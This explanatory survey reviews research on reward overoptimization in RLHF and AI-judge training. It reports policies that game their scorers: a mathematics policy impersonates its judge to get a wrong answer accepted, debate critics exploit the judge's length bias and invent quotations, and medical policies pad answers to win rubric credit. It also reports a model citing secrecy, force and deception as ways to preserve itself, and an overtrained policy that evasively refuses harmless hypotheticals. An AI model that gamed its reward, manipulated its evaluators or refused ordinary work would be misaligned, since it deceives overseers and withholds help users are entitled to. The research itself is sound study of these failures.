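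Gao and colleagues give an example of this using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples to choose from, the reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

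The potholes are a reminder that the gold model was itself only a model trained on human comparisons, but it supplied every label in the experiment and defined what counted as quality. The standard evidence for overoptimization in RLHF therefore comes, strictly speaking, from an experiment with AI feedback.

The design also limits what the curves can show. A policy can exploit both imitation errors, where the reward model mispredicts its rater's judgment, and rating errors, where the rater is wrong. Because the study treated the gold model's judgments as the truth, only imitation errors could lower measured quality. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

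### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random noise in the proxy reward can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a rise of 2 points in proxy reward brings a rise of 1 point in quality. Quality falls only if the proxy's errors favor particular kinds of answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

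Optimizing against an imperfect proxy often produces improvement followed by decline, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of selection at answer time in which such proxies could also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery, depending on the conditions.

The same curve can appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. The reinforcement learning formula still described the results well when GPT-4's comparisons were the reference measure, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

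### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better results but couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

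The argument models optimization as picking the best of many random candidates. The best of M draws from a normal distribution rises only with the square root of ln M, and comparisons can't identify a better answer than the best one they cover. Once the policy's distance from the starting model, K, exceeds roughly ln M, the policy has used up the information in the labels, and moving further risks overoptimization.

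To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold rater and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Across that range, the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold, but √(ln M) grows only about 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The measured peaks followed this slow growth closely, even when added noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), while √M fitted far worse (0.803). There is therefore good evidence that the peaks grow slowly, but somewhat weaker evidence for the exact formula.

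This matters for AI feedback because cheap labels are one of its main attractions. Under the formula, collecting a million AI comparisons instead of 10,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 22%, assuming the labels are right. A larger dataset helps the reward model imitate the judge more accurately, but it doesn't correct the judge's own rating errors. However, Aouad and colleagues chose or reweighted answers from a fixed pool, and they have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

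### Overtrained constitutional models

Bai and colleagues reported that when the first constitution-trained models were trained for too long, they responded too harshly to harmful questions and included stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", in most of those answers. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were worthy exactly as they were.

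Bai and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, attributed this to overoptimization. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions, which seemed to help. Using 16 principles instead of one made the preference model more robust. Clamping the judge's probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the tighter range they settled on helped more. They judged the changes in behavior by reading outputs and didn't report how often the stock phrases appeared, so the size of the problem and the effect of each fix are unknown.

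It is also unclear whether the AI labels were responsible. The preference model had learned about helpfulness from human comparisons, and people may well have liked reassuring answers. The model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness failed in a different way. Its harmlessness ratings fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect the cause was its growing evasiveness, which the final test penalized. Each policy seems to have exaggerated something its labels rewarded.

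### A long run against an AI judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured overoptimization against an AI judge on competition-style mathematics problems, keeping the answer key out of training. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen throughout training. The judge read the problem and the policy's solution, but not the policy's private reasoning or the correct answer. The researchers told it to decide whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favor.

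The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The researchers wanted the policy to become more capable than the judge because developers may use one generation of models to supervise the training of a more capable one.

They tracked the policy's accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With TP and TN for the correct and incorrect answers that the judge classifies rightly, FP for wrong answers it accepts and FN for right answers it rejects,

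MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a policy gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If the judge later accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, its verdicts are still correct 72% of the time, but the MCC falls to 0.20 because the judge now accepts almost everything.

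When Kenton and colleagues trained the policy against the judge alone, reward kept rising on both training and new problems. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's MCC declined steadily. A policy trained with the answer key as its reward reached a higher accuracy and leveled off, so the drop in accuracy wasn't caused by the model being too small for the task or by long training in general.

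Changes in the policy's solutions explain the numbers. The policy asserted its conclusions with great authority, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. It also inserted commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often just repeating the policy's steps.

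Late in training, the policy attempted a problem about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and at lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy's solution treated each of letters 1 to 7 as either already typed or still to be typed, which gives 2⁷, or 128 orders. It left out that letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The correct answer is 704. After this short argument, the policy added a long passage that approved each step on behalf of the judge and an imaginary critic ("Bob can't find flaws"), and predicted an "Easy win". The judge restated the argument and accepted it.

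In 2022, Gao and colleagues didn't expect their curves to cover a policy that actively manipulates its scorer, because models were then too weak to do this. The impersonation looks like an early form of such manipulation, although reinforcement learning could produce it without the policy planning it, because solutions containing such commentary scored higher.

The policy's tricks for exploiting the judge also carried over to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. The policy earned much more reward on training problems than on new ones when the answer key supplied the reward, but the gap was far smaller when the judge did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly every problem, whereas a mathematical method helps with only some. This would explain why even a few exploitable prompts could change a policy's behavior widely.

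### Changes to the judge that backfired

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit it sooner. Solutions included remarks such as "The judge is convinced", and the judge mostly echoed the policy's reasoning. (Whether a judge that reasons longer is safe is a separate question, taken up under the errors specific to AI judges.)

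Pairwise comparison was a less obvious failure. The researchers showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, hoping that a correct solution would make the error in an incorrect one easier to notice. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, and when both solutions were wrong, the comparison still rewarded one of them. This was a preliminary experiment in mathematics, but the result is a concern for AI feedback more generally because many RLAIF methods collect their labels by comparison.

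Asking the policy for short, numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, also gave worse results than the basic setup. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format interfered with the mathematics.

### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues favor debate as the remedy. One player, Alice, solves the problem, and another, Bob, writes a critique of her solution. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's answer is correct. If six of its eight votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same policy plays both roles with different prompts, and training improves it in both. After training, developers keep only Alice's solution.

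| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Falls |
| AI judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | Roughly steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Roughly steady |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Comparing peak performance understates debate's benefit, because the researchers used the answer key to find the peaks. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, and a policy trained against the judge alone gets worse if training goes on too long.

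To keep the two players stable in debate, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained Alice on only half of each batch. Debate therefore put less pressure on the judge per training step, which probably explains some of its durability. The two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from three runs with the judge alone and four with debate. The paper puts the probability that debate is better at 99.9% but acknowledges that the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent, which makes it overconfident.

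Less optimization pressure per step can't easily explain the higher peak or the change in Alice's solutions. Late in debate training, Alice still took shortcuts but no longer used the impersonation and other hacks seen without a critic. A critic can keep an exploit from earning reward by pointing out an error the judge would have missed. In one problem, Alice had to minimize an expression over positive numbers and took the smallest value that one necessary condition allowed. Bob replied that no positive numbers reach that value, because an equation that needs three positive roots would then have only one real root. The judge worked through the objection and rejected Alice's answer. In another debate, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection.

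Finding an error is much harder for a weak judge than checking one that someone else has found. This would explain why the weakened judge gained most from extra rounds. Its verdicts deteriorated most without a critic, less when Bob wrote a critique, and least when Alice could also reply. With the reply, final accuracy nearly matched debate under the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand which exploits debate prevents or why accuracy stays below the answer-key result.

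Experiments disagree about whether the critic has to keep learning. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection instead of training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both players. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score made them more likely to win but less accurate. An ordinary prompted critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and selecting the strongest critiques added almost nothing. But these tests covered only 28 problems in three domains and selected from at most 20 solutions at a time. A fixed critic may be enough for that amount of selection and still fail once a policy has had thousands of chances to learn what the critic overlooks.

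### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate adds a second player with a reason to mislead the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, a correct solution gets no more reward than an incorrect one, so the policy no longer learns mathematics from the reward.

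Bob has an advantage because he can tailor his critique to a finished solution, while Alice has to prepare for any objection. He also benefits whenever the judge rejects her answer, even if it is correct. The researchers prevented the collapse by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. Bob still used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject supposedly catastrophic errors. Against the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit also discourages some valid critiques.

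Instructing Bob to be honest made no lasting difference. One version of his prompt told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, both versions attacked and nitpicked alike because both were rewarded equally for it. The reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she soon learned to ignore this and solve the problems. These instructions were for the players and were not the judge's standard, but the results suggest that a principle has little effect on a policy if the reward favors breaking it.

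Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob, the critic, to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, because in their view only Alice's solution has to be correct and well behaved. In support, Kenton and colleagues cite one experiment by another team in which solutions became more accurate even though the critic was fooling the judge. The collapse without a word limit shows that this can't be relied on. In a separate test, Bob learned to classify solutions well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This suggests that the critic's knowledge doesn't automatically reach the judge.

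### From mathematics to value judgments

Developers most need AI judges for tasks with no answer key, such as deciding whether advice is considerate or a refusal is justified. Results from mathematics may not carry over to these tasks. Once a critic points to a false step in algebra, even a weak judge can often confirm the error. Someone who objects that an answer is cold or one-sided may have no equally decisive evidence. The judge then has to weigh one plausible argument against another, and Kenton and colleagues expect sound reasoning to be harder to separate from persuasion and flattery in such cases.

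Judging was also harder in mathematics because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Even after finding a flaw, it might have to solve the whole problem to see whether the answer was right anyway. A critic might help more than it did here on tasks where a serious flaw is enough to reject an answer.

Overoptimization is also harder to measure without known correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger AI judge as the reference measure, but that judge may share the training judge's biases. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), for example, trained policies on AI judges' preferences and evaluated the results with another judge from the same Qwen3 family, without human evaluation. It acknowledges that part of the measured improvement could reflect agreement between the judges rather than human preferences. If two judges share a bias, both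 scores can keep rising while the answers get worse for readers.

### Whether the source of the labels matters

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, quality fell because small reward models copied their rater imperfectly. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the judge scored every solution directly, with no reward model copying it, so quality fell because of the judge's own errors. The similar curves therefore have different causes, and the source of the labels matters more for errors in the judge than for errors in copying it.

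Imitation errors arise with both human and AI labels, since a reward model has to generalize from a limited set of either. Collecting more AI labels can reduce these errors, though slowly, and having the AI judge score answers directly can avoid them. Rating errors depend much more on the rater. A person grading the secretary problem might also miss the role of letter 9, but would probably be suspicious of a solution that includes self-praise written as if by the grader. Kenton and colleagues didn't show the solutions to people, so this is a guess.

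Direct scoring also makes rating errors easier to find, because the policy trains on the judge's score for every new answer instead of on a fixed record of human judgments. Switching from human labels to a live judge may therefore remove one cause of overoptimization but make the other, rating errors, easier to exploit.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. In every setup they tried without a critic, the policy learned to exploit the judge. However, their judge was weaker than the policy, and they tested only one kind of task. The hypothesis would also be hard to test with human judges, who can't score every answer in such a long run. Researchers could more feasibly compare human and AI feedback by fitting one reward model to human labels and another to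 AI labels for the same answers, then training copies of the same policy against each for equally long. Experts who supplied neither set of labels could check the results throughout.

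## When the written standard leaves something out

The long mathematics run against an AI judge had a complete standard, which was that a solution was good if its final answer was correct. Standards for open-ended answers are rarely complete. Training against them can go wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion, for example by accepting an answer that doesn't meet it, or because the standard omits something that matters, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

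Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly can't correct for what the rubric omits. In the burn rubric from earlier, an answer that meets every criterion except the one about pain relief scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. Suppose the policy adds a paragraph recommending a painkiller at a dangerous dose. The judge has to raise the reward to 1.0 because the answer now mentions pain relief, and it can't deduct anything for the dose because no criterion covers doses.

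### When the judge misapplies the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two errors separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On answers from the model before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

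The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its scores and the training judge's came from how they applied the rubric. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

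Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If all three panel members reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as wrong only when all three members reject it, so the other criterion with weight 1 wouldn't count even if two of them rejected it.

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. More capable policies didn't avoid the problem. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

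A rising rate can mean that false credits are increasing or that genuine ones are decreasing. If genuine new credit falls from 60 points to 20 while false credit stays at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. Both probably happened here, since the panel's score leveled off and Mahmoud and colleagues also report that false credits became more numerous during training. Results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark with physicians' rubrics, are consistent with this. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

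The panel isn't a perfect reference either. Its models scored 79–81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, while the strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one scored 75–76. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the verdicts counted as its errors may be the panel's mistakes instead.

*MetaRubric* (2026) found a worse outcome in a similar experiment. It trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as judge, and the panel's scores fell overall while the training reward rose. The judges sometimes gave high marks for information absent from the answer. Switching to a newer small judge evidently isn't enough to prevent these failures.

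### Three recurring misjudgments

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the judge had erred in each of 53,447 cases where it wrongly gave credit, then had a smaller model sort the explanations. Three kinds of error were about equally common. One medical criterion can illustrate all three. It requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

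In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. The answer might compare plasma with red cells, for example, but never mention dilution. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as stated. If an answer said only that pregnancy dilutes the blood, the judge might infer the comparison. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted too loose a match, perhaps a general remark that blood volume increases.

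The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the errors come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions and was told to describe only the logical structure of each error, which could have made different errors look alike.

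### A warning signal and its blind spot

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers, and calculate how likely the policy would be to write those answers with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

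If the averages are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap and the panel's score had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The judge's own reward didn't indicate this peak, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

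The untrained policy was already good at following a rubric included in its prompt. The panel scored it 0.75 with the medical rubric and 0.25 without, and training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above about 0.38. Much of what the policy lacked was knowledge of the rubric's criteria.

The rubric also limits the signal, because it defines the signal's target. If following the rubric produces padded answers, a policy that learns to pad will close the gap. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but the answers were worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

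### A better judge and worse answers

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model to the medical policy trained with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged the answers against the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench's prompts:

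| Quality | Medical test prompts, original → trained | HealthBench, original → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

A strong judge cut the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science, but the science policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

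A possible reason is that criteria rewarding the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria penalizing errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can mislead.

Over training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share it met of the criteria about errors and unwanted material fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them.

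HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of their weight on presence, and Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with the weaker effects on HealthBench. That balance can't explain the smaller decline in the table, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them. A difference between the two sets of prompts is a more likely explanation.

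The 78.4% figure also depends on the instructions the judges had in place of a rubric, which were to count false claims and to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. These instructions were in effect a second written standard that happened to include what the first had omitted. No doctors or patients compared the answers. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting, and they acknowledge that their explanation rests on correlations.

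### Is omission the cause?

Changing the reward is a better test of the explanation than measuring correlations. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same collection of medical rubrics, but added a precision term to the reward. Precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and needed. A policy trained on rubric coverage alone beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons. With the precision term, the policy won 68.0%, at similar coverage. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

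This is good evidence that the missing penalties caused much of the damage. The size of the gain is less certain, because Ryu and colleagues used the same judging instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues, and those instructions favor the same qualities the new term rewards. The trained policy still outperformed the original when Ryu and colleagues tried other instructions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers the rival explanation that the weighted sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points. In its experiments, which used three random seeds, training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised rubric coverage on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, a score on physicians' criteria that training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria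 for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

Regrouping the criteria recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Their wording stayed the same, but an answer now earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in that group. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of the loss. So the way the reward adds up criteria matters, but two-thirds of the loss remained after the regrouping.

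Another test in the paper suggests that both explanations are partly right. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward before any training. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point. Naming an extra item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, so a policy could raise its reward by replacing the recommendation with a few medical terms. Recommending an unwarranted high-risk test changed the reward by just 0.3 points because no criterion forbade it. The results for naming an item and deleting the recommendation reflect the weighted sum, while the result for the high-risk test reflects an omission from the criteria.

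The paper also shows that the result can depend on the evaluator. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of medical comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. In science, the figures were 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90% for GPT-5.6-luna. The reversal is therefore well supported in medicine and disputed in science, but absent in dialogue and writing, where both evaluators usually preferred the trained model.

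This failure isn't inevitable, even when rubrics supply the reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a policy that learned to rewrite users' questions as search queries. The researchers used a rubric in training only after it had ranked rewrites as experts did and its scores had tracked human labels of retrieval quality on new examples. The paper reports that the training reward and independent judges' ratings then rose together. A search query is short and has a single purpose, so there is less for a rubric to omit than in a medical consultation.

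### Whether general principles leave fewer gaps

If nobody can list everything, a broad principle might work better than a long list. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of this idea at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They started from a gap in human preference data. When they asked a model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. Reward models trained on human preferences were also poor at recognizing such statements.

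The researchers wrote four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They also wrote a general constitution of nine principles, all variations on choosing the answer that is best for humanity. An AI judge applied each constitution to pairs of answers, and preference models learned from its choices.

The general constitution worked nearly as well as the specific one for several traits, but only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters. It did worst on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where the model favored the safer of two answers only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest the link between this trait and the good of humanity is less obvious. But the general principles also covered harms they never mentioned. The resulting preference model recognized ordinary harmful answers better than one trained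 on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

But none of the nine principles concerned being useful. A policy trained on these labels alone performed best around step 250 and then became evasive. When asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the starting model picked immortality, but by step 250 the policy replied that it couldn't answer questions about hypothetical choices. It also often began other answers with "I am not designed to". The researchers filled this gap in the written standard by adding an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness, and the policy trained on both did not become evasive.

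The evasive policy looked like a failure on one measure but not on another. Crowdworkers, whom the researchers had told to penalize evasion, rated it as less harmless late in training. According to an automatic harmfulness score that did not account for evasion, it was the most harmless policy in the experiment.

A general principle covers more subjects but leaves more for the judge to decide. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because a model's concept of what is good for humanity presumably comes from its pretraining data and may vary with culture and language.

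### How detailed specifications fail

A detailed specification leaves less to the judge's interpretation, but it also contains more rules that can conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document of rules and examples. They had language models write more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as doing what a user asks and avoiding a one-sided claim. Twelve models answered the requests, and the researchers rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favored each value. They used the spread of the ratings to find requests on which the models disagreed.

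Three AI judges then read the whole specification and decided by majority whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. All five models failed on the same requests in 1.1% of a random sample, and in 5.1% of the cases where the models disagreed with each other. If very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. The researchers found such cases, in which helping with a risky but possibly legitimate request broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. But a shared fault in their training could also make all five models fail, so the percentages don't directly measure how often the rules contradict each other.

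Some requests exposed omissions in the written standard. In one, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense. Every OpenAI model rightly declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but some suggested safe alternatives and others only refused. All the answers counted as compliant, so training that rewarded compliance alone would not favor the more useful refusals.

The judges also disagreed about what the specification required. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of them agreed 68–77% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

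(average agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.72 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. In another case, o3 rejected an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the text rather than carelessness.

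The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. When judges read the specification differently, the choice of judge determines what it means in training. A policy trained with o3 as its judge would learn that leaving out evolution is acceptable, while one trained with Claude 4 Sonnet would learn that it isn't.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

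Developers often have a language model write the rubrics as well as apply them. The model can write mistakes into a rubric, and even a judge that applies the rubric faithfully will then enforce them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 questions that an honest model cannot answer from the documents supplied, so a good answer explains what is missing.

One question asked for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for 0.0%, reasoning that no trials meant no chance of benefit. The judge applied the rubric as written and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that asserted 0.0%, but 36 to an honest answer.

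For the main comparison, eleven models each wrote rubrics for 150 of the questions. An attacking model read each rubric and tried to write a high-scoring answer, and a separate judge scored that answer against the rubric. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as an honest one and a verifier found that it violated a list of permitted and prohibited claims. Claude Opus 5 served as both attacker and verifier. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

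Asking for better rubrics helped only somewhat. On 45 especially hard questions, the researchers told three of the models to write rubrics that rewarded faithful use of the evidence. Exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was large enough to be unlikely by chance, and even that is doubtful after allowing for three comparisons. Rubrics based on the researchers' own lists of permitted and prohibited claims had no exploits on the same 45 questions, which is encouraging, but those lists determined what counted as an exploit.

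The absolute rates depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the verifying model. The exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The experiment involved no training, and the attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy normally has to find out by trial what earns reward. These rates therefore measure how many rubrics can be exploited, not how many a policy would exploit.

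### How the gaps differ from those in human preferences

A person comparing two whole answers can object to something nobody anticipated. A rater who notices the dangerous painkiller dose can reject the answer, and a reward model can learn from many such choices. Even a slight tendency among raters to reject padded answers lowers the score for padding. A rubric with no criterion about padding doesn't penalize it, so padding raises the score whenever it happens to satisfy another criterion.

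Human preference data have gaps where raters fail to notice a problem or no prompt covers it. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong answers that they had no time to check, and Anthropic's model did not learn from helpfulness comparisons to avoid talk of force and deception. Reading more labels would not necessarily have revealed either gap. Gaps in a rubric are easier to find because developers can read the criteria and test the reward on edited answers before training.

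None of these experiments included a matching policy trained on human comparisons, so they can't establish whether written standards or human comparisons leave out more overall. Human raters often favor longer answers and might have rewarded the padded medical answers too.

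## Length, format, tone and favourite words

RLHF models produced padded answers well before anyone trained on rubrics, and by 2023 it was unclear how much of their apparent improvement came from anything other than longer answers.

### How much of RLHF was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open questions. Stack contains preferences inferred from upvotes on technical questions. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model was prompted to write both the better and the worse answers. PPO training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

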